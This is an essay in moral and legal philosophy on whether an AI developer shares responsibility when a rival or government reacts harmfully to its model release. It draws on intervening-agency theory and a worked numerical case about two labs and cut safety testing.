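# Whether AI developers are responsible for how competitors and governments respond to their releases

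## The question and a worked case

When a company releases a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, a competitor may launch its own model sooner and shorten its safety tests. A government may fund a national programme, restrict the technology or give it to its armed forces. "Release" here means making a model available to the public or to customers, including the announcement that shows what it can do. The question is how far the developer is responsible for the harm that some of these reactions cause, and whether it is less to blame because those who reacted are also to blame.

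The question is hard because another agent's free choice comes between the release and the harm, which philosophers call intervening agency. Suppose a launch alarms a rival's managers and they tell their engineers to skip a test, though they could have kept it. It is natural to hold the managers alone responsible for the result, and one old view in law and ethics holds that a free choice like theirs relieves the first agent of responsibility for what follows. But the first developer may have known that its launch would alarm them. If it would never release a model with a 1-in-60 chance of directly causing a disaster, it should explain why it ignores the same chance that its release will lead a competitor to cause one.

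### Four things called responsibility

People who argue over whether a lab is "responsible" for a race are often answering different questions. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, separates them with the example of a guest who knocks over a vase and breaks it. The guest caused the breakage, but a host who asks who is responsible also wants to know whether the guest is at fault, and perhaps whether he should pay. Responsibilities that come with a role, such as a parent's, are a fourth sense, which completes a list that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: "your job, your doing, your liability, your fault". Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, attach conditions to each sense so that people can apply it to accidents involving AI.

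Causing an outcome is the least demanding of the four. Porter and colleagues require only that the agent be one cause among others. They use a test from legal theory, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element in some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Under the more familiar but-for test, an act is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. That test fails when each of several causes would have been enough alone. If two hunters independently shoot a third through the heart at the same moment, neither is a cause under the but-for test, since the victim would have died from the other's bullet. Both are causes under the necessary-element test. Likewise, if two labs release equally alarming models in the same week, each can be a cause of the response even if the other's release would have been enough to provoke it.

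Either test is hard to apply to human decisions, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, many reasons bear on a decision, and sometimes nobody can be sure that the person would have decided differently without one of them. A lab that cuts its testing may be considering its investors, its cash position and several rivals.

Blameworthiness, which means deserving moral criticism for an act or outcome, requires more. On Porter and colleagues' account, the agent must have been a cause, been able in practice to choose otherwise, been in a position to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. So a developer could freely cause a rival's panic, having foreseen it, and still not deserve blame if releasing the model was reasonable. Porter and colleagues count institutions as moral agents because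 the people inside them can choose, so on their view a lab itself can deserve blame.

Liability means being open to bearing costs, such as compensation, in order to prevent or repair a harm. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, explains it as the loss of a right, so that others may impose the cost without wronging the person who bears it. He calls this "accountability", a word Porter and colleagues use for blame. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of legal liability, but they leave employers' liability out of that scheme, and employers answer in court for their employees' wrongs whether or not they caused anything themselves. Lawyers say that the employer "bears the risk". John Gardner, in an entry also called *Causation in the Law*, mentions another possible route to legal responsibility, which is adding to the risk that the outcome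 would occur. If that route is sound, it suits releases rather well, because a release usually changes how likely a rival is to act in a certain way.

In the remaining, forward-looking sense, a developer may have a duty to take other people's reactions into account before it releases anything, whether or not harm ever results. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) uses a thought experiment about OpenMind, an invented company that leads the field in emulating human brains on computers, to argue that a front runner has a special burden to avoid contributing to an ethically perilous race. Part of the argument is that if every company mistreats its emulations for fear of losing to the others, the companies together create the competition they fear.

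Porter and colleagues hold that a responsibility attached to a role should be achievable, given the holder's capabilities and support. On this view, there is a limit to how much foresight such a duty could demand. A large lab can reasonably ask what its two closest competitors will do next month, but a duty to forecast the defence policy of forty governments would fail their test because the lab could not fulfil it.

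### Harm through another agent's choice

Bazargan-Forward gives a definition of agent-mediated harm that is precise enough to test cases against. It applies when three conditions hold:

1. The first agent's act significantly raises the probability that a second agent will voluntarily do something that causes the harm.
2. Without the first act, the second agent would not have done it and the harm would not have occurred.
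3. The first agent knows both of these things, or is in a position to know them.

In one of his examples, a woman lends her car to someone she knows plans to use it in an illegal street race, and the driver hits a pedestrian. In another, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and wrecks property. The third condition, foreseeability, is that the agent knew, or should have known, that the harm was a likely enough result. The worker meets this condition even if he didn't foresee the vandal, because he could have. In a companion case, the worker forgets the parking brake and a gale pushes the bulldozer backward. The damage may be just as bad, but it is not agent-mediated, because the wind does not make choices.

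When the first act is a release, meeting all three conditions of the definition does not settle whether it was wrong. Bazargan-Forward is concerned with first acts that are wrong only because of what they may lead another person to do, whereas a release normally has users who benefit from it.

He also sets aside cases in which something else would have caused the same result, and such cases may be common in AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in November 2026 that US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a second lab would have launched a similar model by the spring, the first lab's launch alarmed a rival sooner and perhaps changed nothing else. Replaceability, the likelihood that someone else would soon have done the same thing, therefore directly affects whether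 the second condition is met.

### Provoking and enabling

The borrowed car and the bulldozer keys are both means, and an agent who supplies the means enables a second agent to act. An agent who instead gives the second a reason to act provokes them. Bazargan-Forward, who calls this "motivating", suspects that the difference matters morally but leaves it to later work.

A launch that alarms a rival by showing how far behind it has fallen provokes that rival but gives it no new tool. Publishing weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, enables rivals because anyone who has them can run and alter the model without going through the developer. Publishing methods also enables rivals. An article in Lawfare on why the race metaphor fails lists voluntary publication as one way a leader's acceleration helps competitors catch up faster. Even a model whose weights stay private can enable rivals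 to some extent through distillation, which uses a large model to train a smaller one. US labs and officials have accused China of distilling American models in order to release open-weight ones, according to NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*. A single release can both provoke and enable rivals, as an impressive model with open weights plainly does.

The two also require different evidence. Investigators may be able to show that a harmful system was derived from particular published weights. To show that a launch provoked a rival's decision, they need to know what the rival's managers were thinking.

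In ordinary speech, "provoke" often implies blame. Kaplan, in *Nonviolent Protesters and Provocations to Violence* (2022), distinguishes a responder who merely feels provoked from an agent who acts as a provocateur by knowingly creating an unjustified risk of a violent response. In one of his examples, a bully threatens to beat a student if she comes to school. She can foresee the beating, but she is within her rights to go. For AI releases, a neutral sense of the word is more useful because it leaves open whether the developer is to blame. In this sense, a provoker is an agent whose act foreseeably gives someone else a reason to act harmfully. The responder is the competitor or government that freely chooses how to react. Provoked harm is harm that the responder causes and would not have caused without the provoker's act.

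### What responders do

The response closest to the original release is a competitor's decision to cut testing. This is a form of racing, in which developers or states move faster or with less care because they fear that a rival will get ahead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, includes the risk that developers or states competing for advantage become more likely to release unsafe systems. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that AI companies were loosening their guardrails as rivalry grew, and that Anthropic had just narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. That is evidence of general pressure, but it does not tie any one company's decision to a particular launch. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*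 (2026) gives more direct evidence of the mechanism. Participants who lagged in a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, though they were playing a game rather than running a company.

Governments and armed forces have their own reasons for responding, often involving other states. President Donald Trump has told US developers that they can't slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins", and NDTV reports that his main concern is China's progress. Developers can also shape the official response. One anonymous expert in the study of 272 experts said that race dynamics contribute directly to more lobbying for deregulation.

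Development in general may also speed up, in which case there may be no single responder to identify. Nikkei counted 16 models launched by ten leading Chinese AI companies in September 2026, according to NDTV, which says the major US labs launched or updated at least ten to twelve that month. Any one of those launches adds only a little to the overall pace.

Responses to a release can be wrongful, reasonable or even good. A lab that drops a test it knows it needs acts wrongly, but a government that starts to require such tests after a worrying launch may be acting reasonably, even if some companies lose money as a result. A rival might also respond with better security or more safety research, in which case the first developer has provoked something good. Competition also doesn't determine what a lab will do. Anthropic faced the same pressures as its rivals, but in November 2026 it delayed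 training its newest model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, as WPXI reported.

### Lab A and Lab B

The numbers in the following case are invented and don't estimate any real lab's behaviour. Lab A releases a strong new model while Lab B, a competitor, is preparing its own and deciding whether to run its full safety tests or cut them. A's release raises the chance that B cuts testing from 30% to 70%. B's model has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident if B tests fully and a 5% chance if B cuts testing. Lab A publishes neither weights nor methods, so its release affects B's accident risk only by provoking B to hurry.

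| | Without A's release | With A's release |
|---|---|---|
| B cuts testing and has an accident | 30% × 5% = 1.5% | 70% × 5% = 3.5% |
| B tests fully and has an accident | 70% × 1% = 0.7% | 30% × 1% = 0.3% |
| Overall chance of an accident by B | 2.2% | 3.8% |

The release raises the chance of an accident by 1.6 percentage points. It makes cuts to testing 40 points more likely, and those cuts raise the chance of an accident by 4 points, so the increase is 40% of 4.

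This product is Bazargan-Forward's formula for the risk that an upstream agent imposes. With one responder, it is always smaller than the risk the responder imposes, which here is 4 points. Part of the feeling that Lab B behaves worse than Lab A may therefore come from the greater danger of B's act, not from B's free choice. He warns, however, that the first act can impose the greater risk when it works through more than one agent. Suppose five labs are each in B's position and decide independently. Lab A's release then raises the chance that at least one of them has an accident from about 10.5% to about 17.6%. That increase of roughly 7 points is more than any single rival adds by cutting its tests.

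In the case with a single rival, suppose that Lab B does have an accident after the release. The first of the three conditions clearly holds, since a jump from 30% to 70% is significant. The third holds if Lab A knew, or could have found out, how B tends to react. The second is uncertain even when all the probabilities are known, because B might have had its accident anyway. If the release never prevents an accident that would otherwise have occurred, 1.6 out of every 3.8 such accidents, or about 42%, would not have happened without it. Before the release, Lab A can weigh an added risk of 1.6 percentage points, but once B has had an accident, it is somewhat more likely than not that the accident would have happened without the release.

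## Whether another agent's free choice ends your responsibility

Lab A's managers could object that this arithmetic is irrelevant because Lab B's managers freely chose to drop their test. Several philosophers and legal scholars have defended this old view that a second agent's free choice relieves the first of responsibility.

### The case for a clean break

Hart and a fellow legal philosopher, Tony Honoré, give the best-known defence of this view in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In a passage that Bazargan-Forward quotes, they write that the "free, deliberate and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, provided that the two are not working together and the second either intends the harm or recklessly risks it.

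An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the appeal. A man puts a bomb beside a prison wall to free some inmates, practically certain that the blast will kill a guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but it goes out. A passing stranger relights it because he would enjoy an explosion, and the blast kills the guard. Under the standard legal doctrine, the bomber did not cause the death, even though he foresaw this kind of death and his bomb was necessary for it.

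According to the encyclopedia, Hart and Honoré reach such results in three steps. First, they apply the but-for test or the necessary-element test. Second, because every event has countless necessary conditions, including the oxygen that lets a fuse burn, they count only free, informed human acts and freak coincidences as causes and treat everything else as background. Third, they hold that an act causes a result only if no other free act or freak coincidence comes between the two. Once the stranger relights the fuse, the bomber's act becomes background, like the oxygen. On this view, Lab A's launch also becomes background if Lab B's managers freely drop a test.

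Hart and Honoré gave free acts this power for two reasons. They wanted to describe people's ordinary concept of causation, because they thought responsibility depended on it. They also relied on agent causation, the idea that a person, rather than earlier events, originates a free action. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish similarly argued that in criminal law "voluntary actions cannot be said to be caused". If nothing outside Lab B caused its managers' decision, then Lab A did not cause the decision or the accident that followed.

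Kadish admitted he could not say much in support of this. He called it "an ingrained view of the world" and found its origin "a bit mysterious". Bazargan-Forward, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, calls the idea "an intuition in search of a foundation".

In 1981, the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to justify the idea that another agent's choice can end your responsibility, while defending the claim that some rights are absolute. In his main example, which Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) sets out for students, terrorists credibly threaten to blow up a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thinks Abrams must refuse. He rejects three familiar explanations: that the deaths would be only a side effect of the refusal, that Abrams would merely let those people die, and that he would not be failing to respect them.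 Gewirth relies instead on what he calls the principle of the intervening action. Under this principle, Abrams is not morally responsible for the deaths if another agent's act comes between his refusal and the explosion, and that agent knows the circumstances and intends the deaths or causes them recklessly. Gewirth's reason is that the terrorists' act is the more direct cause and, unlike the refusal, is sufficient for the deaths as they actually happen.

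A later agent's choice is not sufficient to cause harm by itself, which weakens that reason. A terrorist's decision to destroy a city succeeds only if the detonator works, and a lab that cuts a test usually has no accident. If cutting a test is sufficient only in combination with the other conditions in place, it is hard to see why a launch could not be sufficient in the same way.

The principle also clears people whom it should not. According to course notes from Pomona College, it applies to every action, whether or not anybody's rights are at stake. In *Gewirth's absolutism*, Green (2007) considered a case in which the terrorists demand only Abrams's car keys. If Abrams refuses and they blow up the city, the principle implies that he bears no responsibility. Green also considered the case in which Abrams gives in to the original demand and kills his mother. Because his act comes between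 the terrorists' threat and her death, the principle would apparently clear the terrorists of killing her. Green concluded that the principle failed both tests.

Some of the students suggested limiting the principle to cases that involve rights. Anyone who defends that limit has to explain why a principle that is wrong about responsibility elsewhere is correct when rights are at stake. Even with an explanation, the limited principle would be of little use to a developer, because a company that holds back a model for three months does not usually violate anyone's rights, whereas Abrams can satisfy the terrorists only by violating his mother's right not to be tortured.

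Bernard Williams had a different worry, that people would have little room for their own projects and commitments if anyone else's plans could create duties for them. In his 1973 critique of utilitarianism, he attacked the doctrine of negative responsibility, under which people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. In his best-known example, a captain about to shoot twenty captives offers to free the rest if a visitor, Jim, will shoot one. Williams thought that Jim should probably accept. But he also thought that if Jim refuses, the captain does the killing, and it is misleading to say that Jim causes the deaths through the captain.

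This is a good reason not to hold a developer responsible for every race it might have prevented, but it applies less well to a release. The captain puts Jim in a situation he did nothing to create, whereas a developer that launches a model acts first and chooses the date.

### Blomberg's two killings

Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, challenges the metaphysics behind the idea that a free choice makes a clean break in the causal chain. Beebee (2013), in *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation*, summarises his basic position as the view that when the law uses causal concepts to decide who is liable, those concepts ought to refer to a real relation that does not depend on what people think. On this view, the distinction between an intervening cause and an ordinary one makes sense only if it matches a difference in the world. Hart and Honoré's appeal to common usage then has little force,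 since people could be wrong about causation. Bazargan-Forward considers their appeal to agent causation sufficiently refuted, citing a 2000 article by Moore.

Capps explains that, on Kadish's account, criminal law needs a separate category for accomplices because another person's voluntary act stops the helper from counting as the one who committed the crime. Moore, in *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability*, lists this among the "bad reasons" for treating accomplices as a special case. He takes causation to be a matter of degree, so he does not have to say that causes keep their full strength forever. Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, disputes this part of the theory. He finds that it has counterintuitive results and that Moore's metaphysics does not settle the law's standard puzzles about causation.

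Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, relies on much less metaphysics. He compares two ways a man named Stringer, who wants Mouzone dead, might bring that about.

In *Testimony*, Omar, a notorious robber, believes that the person he loved died in an accidental fall from a balcony. Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered that person and tells Omar, knowing that there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar wants revenge and could resist the desire, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone, then finds him and shoots him. In *Lone Killer*, Stringer finds Mouzone himself and shoots at him, again with a 0.8 probability of killing him, and Mouzone dies.

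Blomberg's symmetry argument, which leads to the conclusion that Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in both cases, has four steps:

1. Stringer directly controls only his decisions and the movements of his body. In *Lone Killer* he bends a finger, and in *Testimony* he moves his lips, tongue and vocal cords.
2. He is to blame for that movement in both cases. He makes it freely, he knows what he is doing and why it matters morally, and he is a competent adult acting on desires of his own. The movement is also wrong and comes from ill will towards Mouzone.
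3. Blame for an act extends to its result if the agent is to blame for the act partly because he intended and foresaw that result, and the act brings it about in roughly the way he expected.
4. In both cases Stringer's movement leads to Mouzone's death in roughly the way he intended and foresaw, so his blame extends to the killing.

The third step is the most important. After Stringer pulls the trigger in *Lone Killer*, the result is no longer up to him, since a bird could fly into the path of the bullet. Nor is it up to him when he is the informer and Omar decides what to do, which may make it seem unfair to blame him. But anyone who blames the gunman for the death, and not just for bending his finger, already accepts that people can be to blame for results that depend partly on luck. Blomberg assumes this without arguing for it, so his argument will not persuade someone who thinks that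 people answer only for what they directly control. But that person cannot use this point to blame the informer less than the gunman, because neither directly controls whether Mouzone dies.

The equal probabilities also matter. Lab B's decision seemed worse than Lab A's partly because it was more dangerous, but Stringer has the same 0.8 chance of success with the story as with the gun.

Blomberg says that Stringer is "fully" to blame in *Testimony*, meaning that Stringer has no excuse and that his blame is in proportion to the harm he intended and foresaw. Omar is fully to blame too, but their blame can differ in degree because Blomberg judges each man by his own attitudes. If Omar kills with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, the brutality does not count against Stringer. Similarly, a developer might be responsible if a rival reacts to its launch by skipping a routine test,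 but hardly if the rival's managers react by forging their safety records, unless the developer had reason to expect forgery.

### Objections from free will and control

Some philosophers would deny that Stringer causes the killing, because they think a decision that is really up to Omar cannot have a cause outside him. Kadish makes the same point, but Blomberg thinks this view cannot account for ordinary life. When a tourist asks for directions, her question causes a passer-by to answer, even though he could have walked on.

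Blomberg also replies to those who believe that free choices are undetermined. Suppose Stringer puts poison in Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote. Omar can decide whether the poison kills Mouzone, but if he withholds the antidote, the poison is still a cause of the death. In the same way, Omar can decide whether Stringer's story leads to a killing, but if he lets it, the story is one of the causes. Stringer can still make a reasonable forecast of Omar's free choice, because he knows what Omar fears, wants and values.

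A more sophisticated objection concerns control. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Marius Usher hold that to control a result, an agent needs a robust connection to it, meaning one that would survive small changes in circumstances. Someone who fires a bullet at close range usually has such a connection to hitting the target. Omar is much less reliable than a bullet because he has other desires and keeps learning new things, and he might give up the plan if he saw a police car outside Mouzone's house. If responsibility requires robustness, Stringer is less responsible in *Testimony*.

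Blomberg answers that some people are extremely reliable. Omar's habit of avenging the people he loves might be so strong that almost nothing would stop him. More importantly, a fragile connection does not excuse a killer who can predict the outcome, even if the killer uses an absurdly complicated machine. Blomberg takes a more extreme case from Alfred Mele, in which a supremely intelligent being called Diana knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe. She creates an embryo that she knows will grow into someone who performs a particular act thirty years later. If the act is a killing, Diana is responsible for it, even though the slightest change in the world might have prevented it.

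For Blomberg, then, robustness matters mainly because it makes results easier to foresee. He cites Michael Zimmerman's 1985 article *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* at this point in his argument. The reply succeeds as philosophy, but a practical problem remains. No developer has Diana's knowledge, and a rival's decision may depend on a board meeting that could have gone either way. When a reaction is that fragile, the developer usually can't foresee it well and so is less responsible for it.

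Blomberg's last argument compares telling the truth with lying. In *Deception*, the death was an accident, but Stringer uses fabricated evidence to convince Omar that Mouzone was the murderer. The chance that Omar will kill is again 0.8. Most people would hold Stringer responsible, and even Hart and Honoré allow that someone who uses threats, lies or authority can cause another person's crime. But in *Testimony*, Stringer can predict Omar's reaction equally well and wants the same result. The lie may reduce Omar's blame, but Blomberg sees no reason why that should increase Stringer's.

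The legal doctrine may be narrower than it appears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intervener in Anglo-American law breaks the causal chain only if he acts independently of any motive the defendant supplied. The stranger at the prison wall wanted to see an explosion, and the bomber did nothing to make him want it. But a provoker does supply a motive, so if this condition is part of the principle, the principle does not obviously cover provocation. Blomberg nevertheless believes that, in every legal system he knows, Stringer would escape legal liability in *Testimony*.

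### Hosein's middle view and Frowe's fire

Each free choice may weaken, rather than end, the responsibility of the people who acted before it. The philosopher Adam Hosein proposes this in a debate about whether civilians who contribute to an unjust war, for example by making ammunition, can be liable to defensive killing. They are liable if a potential victim would not wrong them by killing them when this is necessary to save herself. Hosein thinks most of them are not liable, because soldiers, officers and politicians all make choices between the factory and the victim, and he holds that people are less responsible for a harm the further they are from it.

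How much responsibility the first agent loses depends on how many choices come in between and how free they are. Hosein accepts that one free choice may make little difference. If a man pesters his friend for a gun, saying he means to kill someone with it, and the friend hands it over, the friend can still be liable to defensive killing. Hosein also accepts that a Nazi who forces a mayor to shoot a citizen, by threatening to shoot more people if he refuses, keeps nearly all his responsibility, because the mayor's choice is barely free.

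Helen Frowe, who defends the view that many civilians can be liable, replies with a pair of cases. In *Fuel*, ten people find a tiny fire that is about to burn out in a house, and decide to make it bigger. They know the owner cannot get out and that a big enough fire will kill her. They pass logs down a line, and the last person throws them on the fire. The owner can save herself only by killing one of the ten. On Hosein's view, the person at the fire is the most responsible, and each person behind is a little less responsible than the one in front. If the line were long enough, the people furthest from the fire would not be liable at all.

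In *Circle*, the same ten people stand around the fire and each throws logs on it. All ten are now close to the harm, so Hosein's view makes all of them liable. Frowe finds it incredible that some of them could gain protection from defensive killing by standing in a line instead of a circle.

Frowe adds a case in which the contributor is not part of a team, since someone might object that the people in *Fuel* are all liable because they kill together. Albert discovers that his neighbours are hiding Beth, a Jew, in their attic, and plans to tell the Nazi authorities. He will not take part in the raid and has no control over the officers. An official will take down his report, a superior will decide whether to act on it, and others will seize Beth and put her on a train to a camp where she will be killed. Frowe thinks Beth may kill Albert if that is the only way to stop him, however many people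 must make choices after him.

She also explains that distance from a harm often seems to reduce responsibility because people far back in a chain tend to know less about where it leads. A shop assistant who sells a gun later used in a robbery is in a different position from someone who lends it to the robber for that purpose, but the difference is in what each could foresee. Extra people do not always make a result harder to foresee. For example, four relay runners are more likely to get a baton to the finishing line than one runner covering the whole distance.

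The other part of her explanation is necessity, the requirement that defensive force be needed to prevent the harm. People hesitate to approve of killing a bomb-maker whose devices somebody else will plant next week, because the police might catch that person first. They should hesitate just as much if the bomb-maker will plant the devices herself after driving for several days. Both plans leave time for something to go wrong, but only the first involves another agent's choice.

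*Fuel* and *Circle* are persuasive against the claim that distance alone matters, because they differ only in how the people are arranged. But the ten people want the fire to grow and are almost certain of what it will do, so we can infer little from the cases about someone who merely runs a risk that others will react badly. Frowe thinks foresight can be enough for liability when the chance of harm is high, and she argues that it is high enough for workers in a munitions factory. That judgement is harder to apply to a product that isn't meant to kill anyone.

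### How far the arguments reach a release

Frowe also limits her argument by setting aside cases in which one act provokes another. In her example, a British airman bombs a German factory and a German airman bombs a British factory in retaliation. Some writers call the retaliation an intervening act, but Frowe considers this kind of triggering morally distinct from supplying the means to a harm. Her cases therefore bear on releases that enable harm, such as publishing model weights that another group uses in an attack. They do not show that merely alarming a rival with a launch should count in the same way.

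*Testimony* does involve provocation. Omar already has a gun, and Stringer gives him a reason to use it. But Stringer wants Mouzone dead, whereas developers usually foresee racing without wanting it. A lab may even hope that its rival will stay careful. Neither argument, in its strict form, therefore covers the ordinary release, which provokes rivals unintentionally.

Blomberg offers some material for extending his account. He thinks that a person can recklessly or negligently bring about another's free wrongdoing and be responsible for it, though less than fully to blame. His principle for responsibility, which is separate from his principle for blame, adapts an earlier one by the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, under which foreseeing the result was enough. In one of his examples, a doctor carelessly fails to tell a colleague that a standard treatment harms premature babies, and a baby suffers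 when the colleague uses it. Blomberg holds the doctor to blame both for the harm and for the colleague's use of the treatment. But the colleague didn't know about the danger, so the example doesn't show whether the doctor would still be to blame if the colleague had known.

Blomberg also applies "less than fully" to people who cause harm alone, so the phrase does not imply that another person's choice takes away part of the blame. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian is less to blame than one who got drunk in order to run people over. The difference lies in the driver's attitude, since no other agent comes between either driver and the victim. To judge whether a rival's choice reduces its blame, a developer that foresees a reckless response without intending it should therefore compare itself with a company that runs a similar risk through its own product. Comparing itself with a murderer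 would not show the effect of the rival's choice, because the murderer also intends the harm.

The two agents in such a comparison do not always seem equally to blame. Suppose Stringer has nothing against Mouzone and tells Omar the truth because he likes to gossip, knowing there is a 0.8 chance that Omar will kill Mouzone. In another version, Stringer shoots at a bottle beside Mouzone's head for fun, with the same chance of killing him. Many people would judge the shooter more harshly. This might be because Omar's free choice reduces the gossip's blame, or because Omar has some claim to know how the person he loved died, while Stringer has no claim to shoot at bottles near people's heads. In the original *Testimony*, the value of the truth did little to justify what Stringer did, since he told it to get Mouzone killed. Without that intention, the value of what he does counts in favor of doing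 it.

A release has value of the same sort, because it gives people a tool they want and often information they need. A developer may therefore be right to release a model despite a risk that would be unjustified if the release had no benefit. This defence rests on the value of the release, so it does not depend on the claim that a rival's choice ends the developer's responsibility for the result.

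Blomberg's and Frowe's arguments seriously weaken the case for a clean break. Its defenders have not explained why another agent's free choice should end your responsibility, and Gewirth's version absolves people who plainly bear some. The narrower idea that free choice somewhat reduces responsibility for unintended provocation is harder to dismiss, and neither *Fuel* nor *Testimony* refutes it. But anyone who relies on it needs a reason beyond poor foresight, since a developer that can predict its rival well does not have that excuse.

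### What Lab A has to answer for

Lab A's release raises the chance that Lab B has a serious accident by 1.6 percentage points. On Gewirth's principle, Lab A is not responsible if B's managers understand the danger and recklessly cut the test anyway. If they honestly believe the test is redundant, their choice is not informed, and even this principle does not absolve Lab A. This result is peculiar because Lab A would be less responsible the more reckless its rival was, although a reckless rival is the most dangerous kind to alarm. Hosein's view would probably leave Lab A with most of its responsibility, since only one company's free choice comes between the release and the accident.

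If free choice does not reduce responsibility by itself, Lab A should treat the 1.6 points as it would treat an equal risk of an equally bad accident with its own model. It can still allow for uncertainty about how B will react. Suppose Lab A thinks B is equally likely to react as described or to leave its testing schedule unchanged. The expected increase in the chance that B cuts testing is then 20 points instead of 40, and the expected increase in the chance of an accident is 0.8 points. Lab A could also halve its estimate of a risk from its own product if it thought there was an even chance that the fault did not exist. But it would not be entitled to the lower figure in either case if it could easily have found out the truth and chose not to.

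Lab A's purpose could change its responsibility without changing any of these probabilities. If its managers timed the launch to panic B into a disastrous mistake, they would be in Stringer's position, and B's freedom to keep its test would not excuse them. If they faked the demonstration that alarmed B, even Hart and Honoré's exception for lies might apply. If they expected B to hurry but did not want it to, their blame would depend on what they could have foreseen and whether the benefits of releasing the model at that time justified the added risk.

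## Whether the responder's blame reduces the provoker's

Lab B's managers deserve blame if they drop a test they know they need. Many people would conclude that Lab A deserves correspondingly less, as though there were a fixed amount of blame for the accident and Lab B had taken most of it. This view is milder than the claim that a free choice ends the first agent's responsibility, because Lab A keeps some of the blame, although its share shrinks as Lab B's conduct gets worse.

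### The bucket and the pie

The political philosopher Robert Nozick rejected the picture of responsibility as a bucket that holds less each time somebody draws from it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Michael Zimmerman gave a fuller argument in his 1985 article "Sharing Responsibility". He observed that when people say several agents share responsibility for an outcome, they often seem to mean that it is divided like a pie, with each agent's slice getting smaller as more agents join in. Zimmerman accepted that several people can be responsible for the same thing, but denied that anyone's responsibility ever shrinks merely because others are responsible too.

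The picture is attractive partly because it is built into ordinary speech. People talk of shifting or apportioning responsibility, and a politician who calls another country "wholly responsible" for a war usually means that his own country is not responsible at all. Some therapists ask patients who feel guilty to draw a pie chart and give a slice to everyone who played a part in what happened. The exercise may help a patient notice causes she had overlooked, but adding another name doesn't necessarily make her less responsible. Compensation also encourages the picture, because accident victims can recover their losses only once, so whatever one company pays, another need not.

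Whatever experiments find about how people actually assign blame, the philosophical question is whether they would be right to assign it in this way.

### Three assassins

Two causes can each be enough to produce an effect, or they can produce it only together. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, illustrates the difference with two people surrounding a tree. If Alice and Bob can each reach all the way round the trunk, each surrounds it, and the tree is surrounded twice. If they have to join hands, they surround it once, together.

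In later work, Kaiserman used three killings to examine what each arrangement does to responsibility:

- *One Assassin*: A shoots V, and the bullet kills him.
- *Two Assassins*: A and B shoot V at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him by itself.
- *Two Assassins (Hardy Victim)*: A and B shoot V at the same moment, but V is so tough that it takes both bullets to kill him. Neither assassin knows this.

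Kaiserman holds that responsibility for an outcome has three dimensions. The causal dimension is how much the act contributed to the outcome. The agential dimension is how freely the agent acted, so a kleptomaniac who compulsively steals a watch is not responsible for the owner's loss. The epistemic dimension is how well the agent could foresee the outcome, so someone who walks her dog on a bright day is not responsible if lightning kills it. A acts equally freely in all three killings and can foresee the death equally well, so any difference in his responsibility must be causal.

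In *Two Assassins*, A's bullet is enough to kill V whether or not B also shoots, so A is as responsible as he would be if he acted alone. This refutes the pie view, because if a fixed amount of responsibility were divided between them, B's involvement would make A less responsible.

*Hardy Victim* is different, because A's bullet is now only part of what killed V and would not have been enough on its own. Kaiserman concludes that A is therefore less responsible for the death. B's guilt makes no difference to this conclusion, because A's bullet would have contributed just as much if B had reasonably believed that his gun held blanks, or if the second gun had been lying on a shelf and had gone off by accident.

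Zimmerman thought that A was no less responsible even in *Hardy Victim*. A bullet kills only if other conditions hold, such as nothing blocking its path and the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest. In *Hardy Victim*, one of those conditions is another person's shot, and Zimmerman saw no reason why this should matter. Kaiserman replies that when we judge responsibility, we treat some facts as causes and others as background, a distinction he takes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who called the background the "causal field". On this view, the second gunshot is a cause, while the absence of a vest is part of the background. Most people would describe the killing this way, but the reply makes A's responsibility depend on what we choose to treat as background, and that choice is much less obvious for an AI release.

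A smaller causal contribution need not mean less blame. In *Hardy Victim*, A thought his bullet would be enough, and V's toughness was a matter of luck. Kaiserman therefore allows that A may be just as blameworthy in this case as when he acts alone.

Both arrangements could arise among AI developers. Two equally alarming launches in the same week are like the bullets in *Two Assassins*, so neither lab can excuse itself by pointing to the other. If Lab B would have kept its test after one launch but dropped it after two, each launching lab contributes less to the result. But a lab that knew about the other launch and expected the combined effect would not obviously be less to blame.

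### When the first act works through the second

Unlike the assassins, who act side by side, a provoker acts through the responder. Kaiserman considers this arrangement in a variation on the relit fuse. A plants a bomb outside V's house and lights the fuse. In the first version, the fuse burns down and V dies. In the second, the fuse goes out, but another of V's enemies happens to walk past and relights it. In the third, lightning relights it.

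A seems much less responsible in the second version than in the first. This can't be because the passing enemy is guilty and takes over some of A's responsibility. A's responsibility also seems reduced in the third version, where lightning takes the enemy's place and there is no one else to blame.

Zimmerman tentatively suggested that other people's actions are often hard to foresee and control. Kaiserman objects that V's death was equally foreseeable in the first two versions, and that only the way it happened was a surprise. Someone who kills with an unusual gun is no less responsible because he misunderstands how it works. Kaiserman thinks the difference is causal, as in *Hardy Victim*. Lighting the fuse was enough to kill V in the first version but not in the other two, where the fuse went out.

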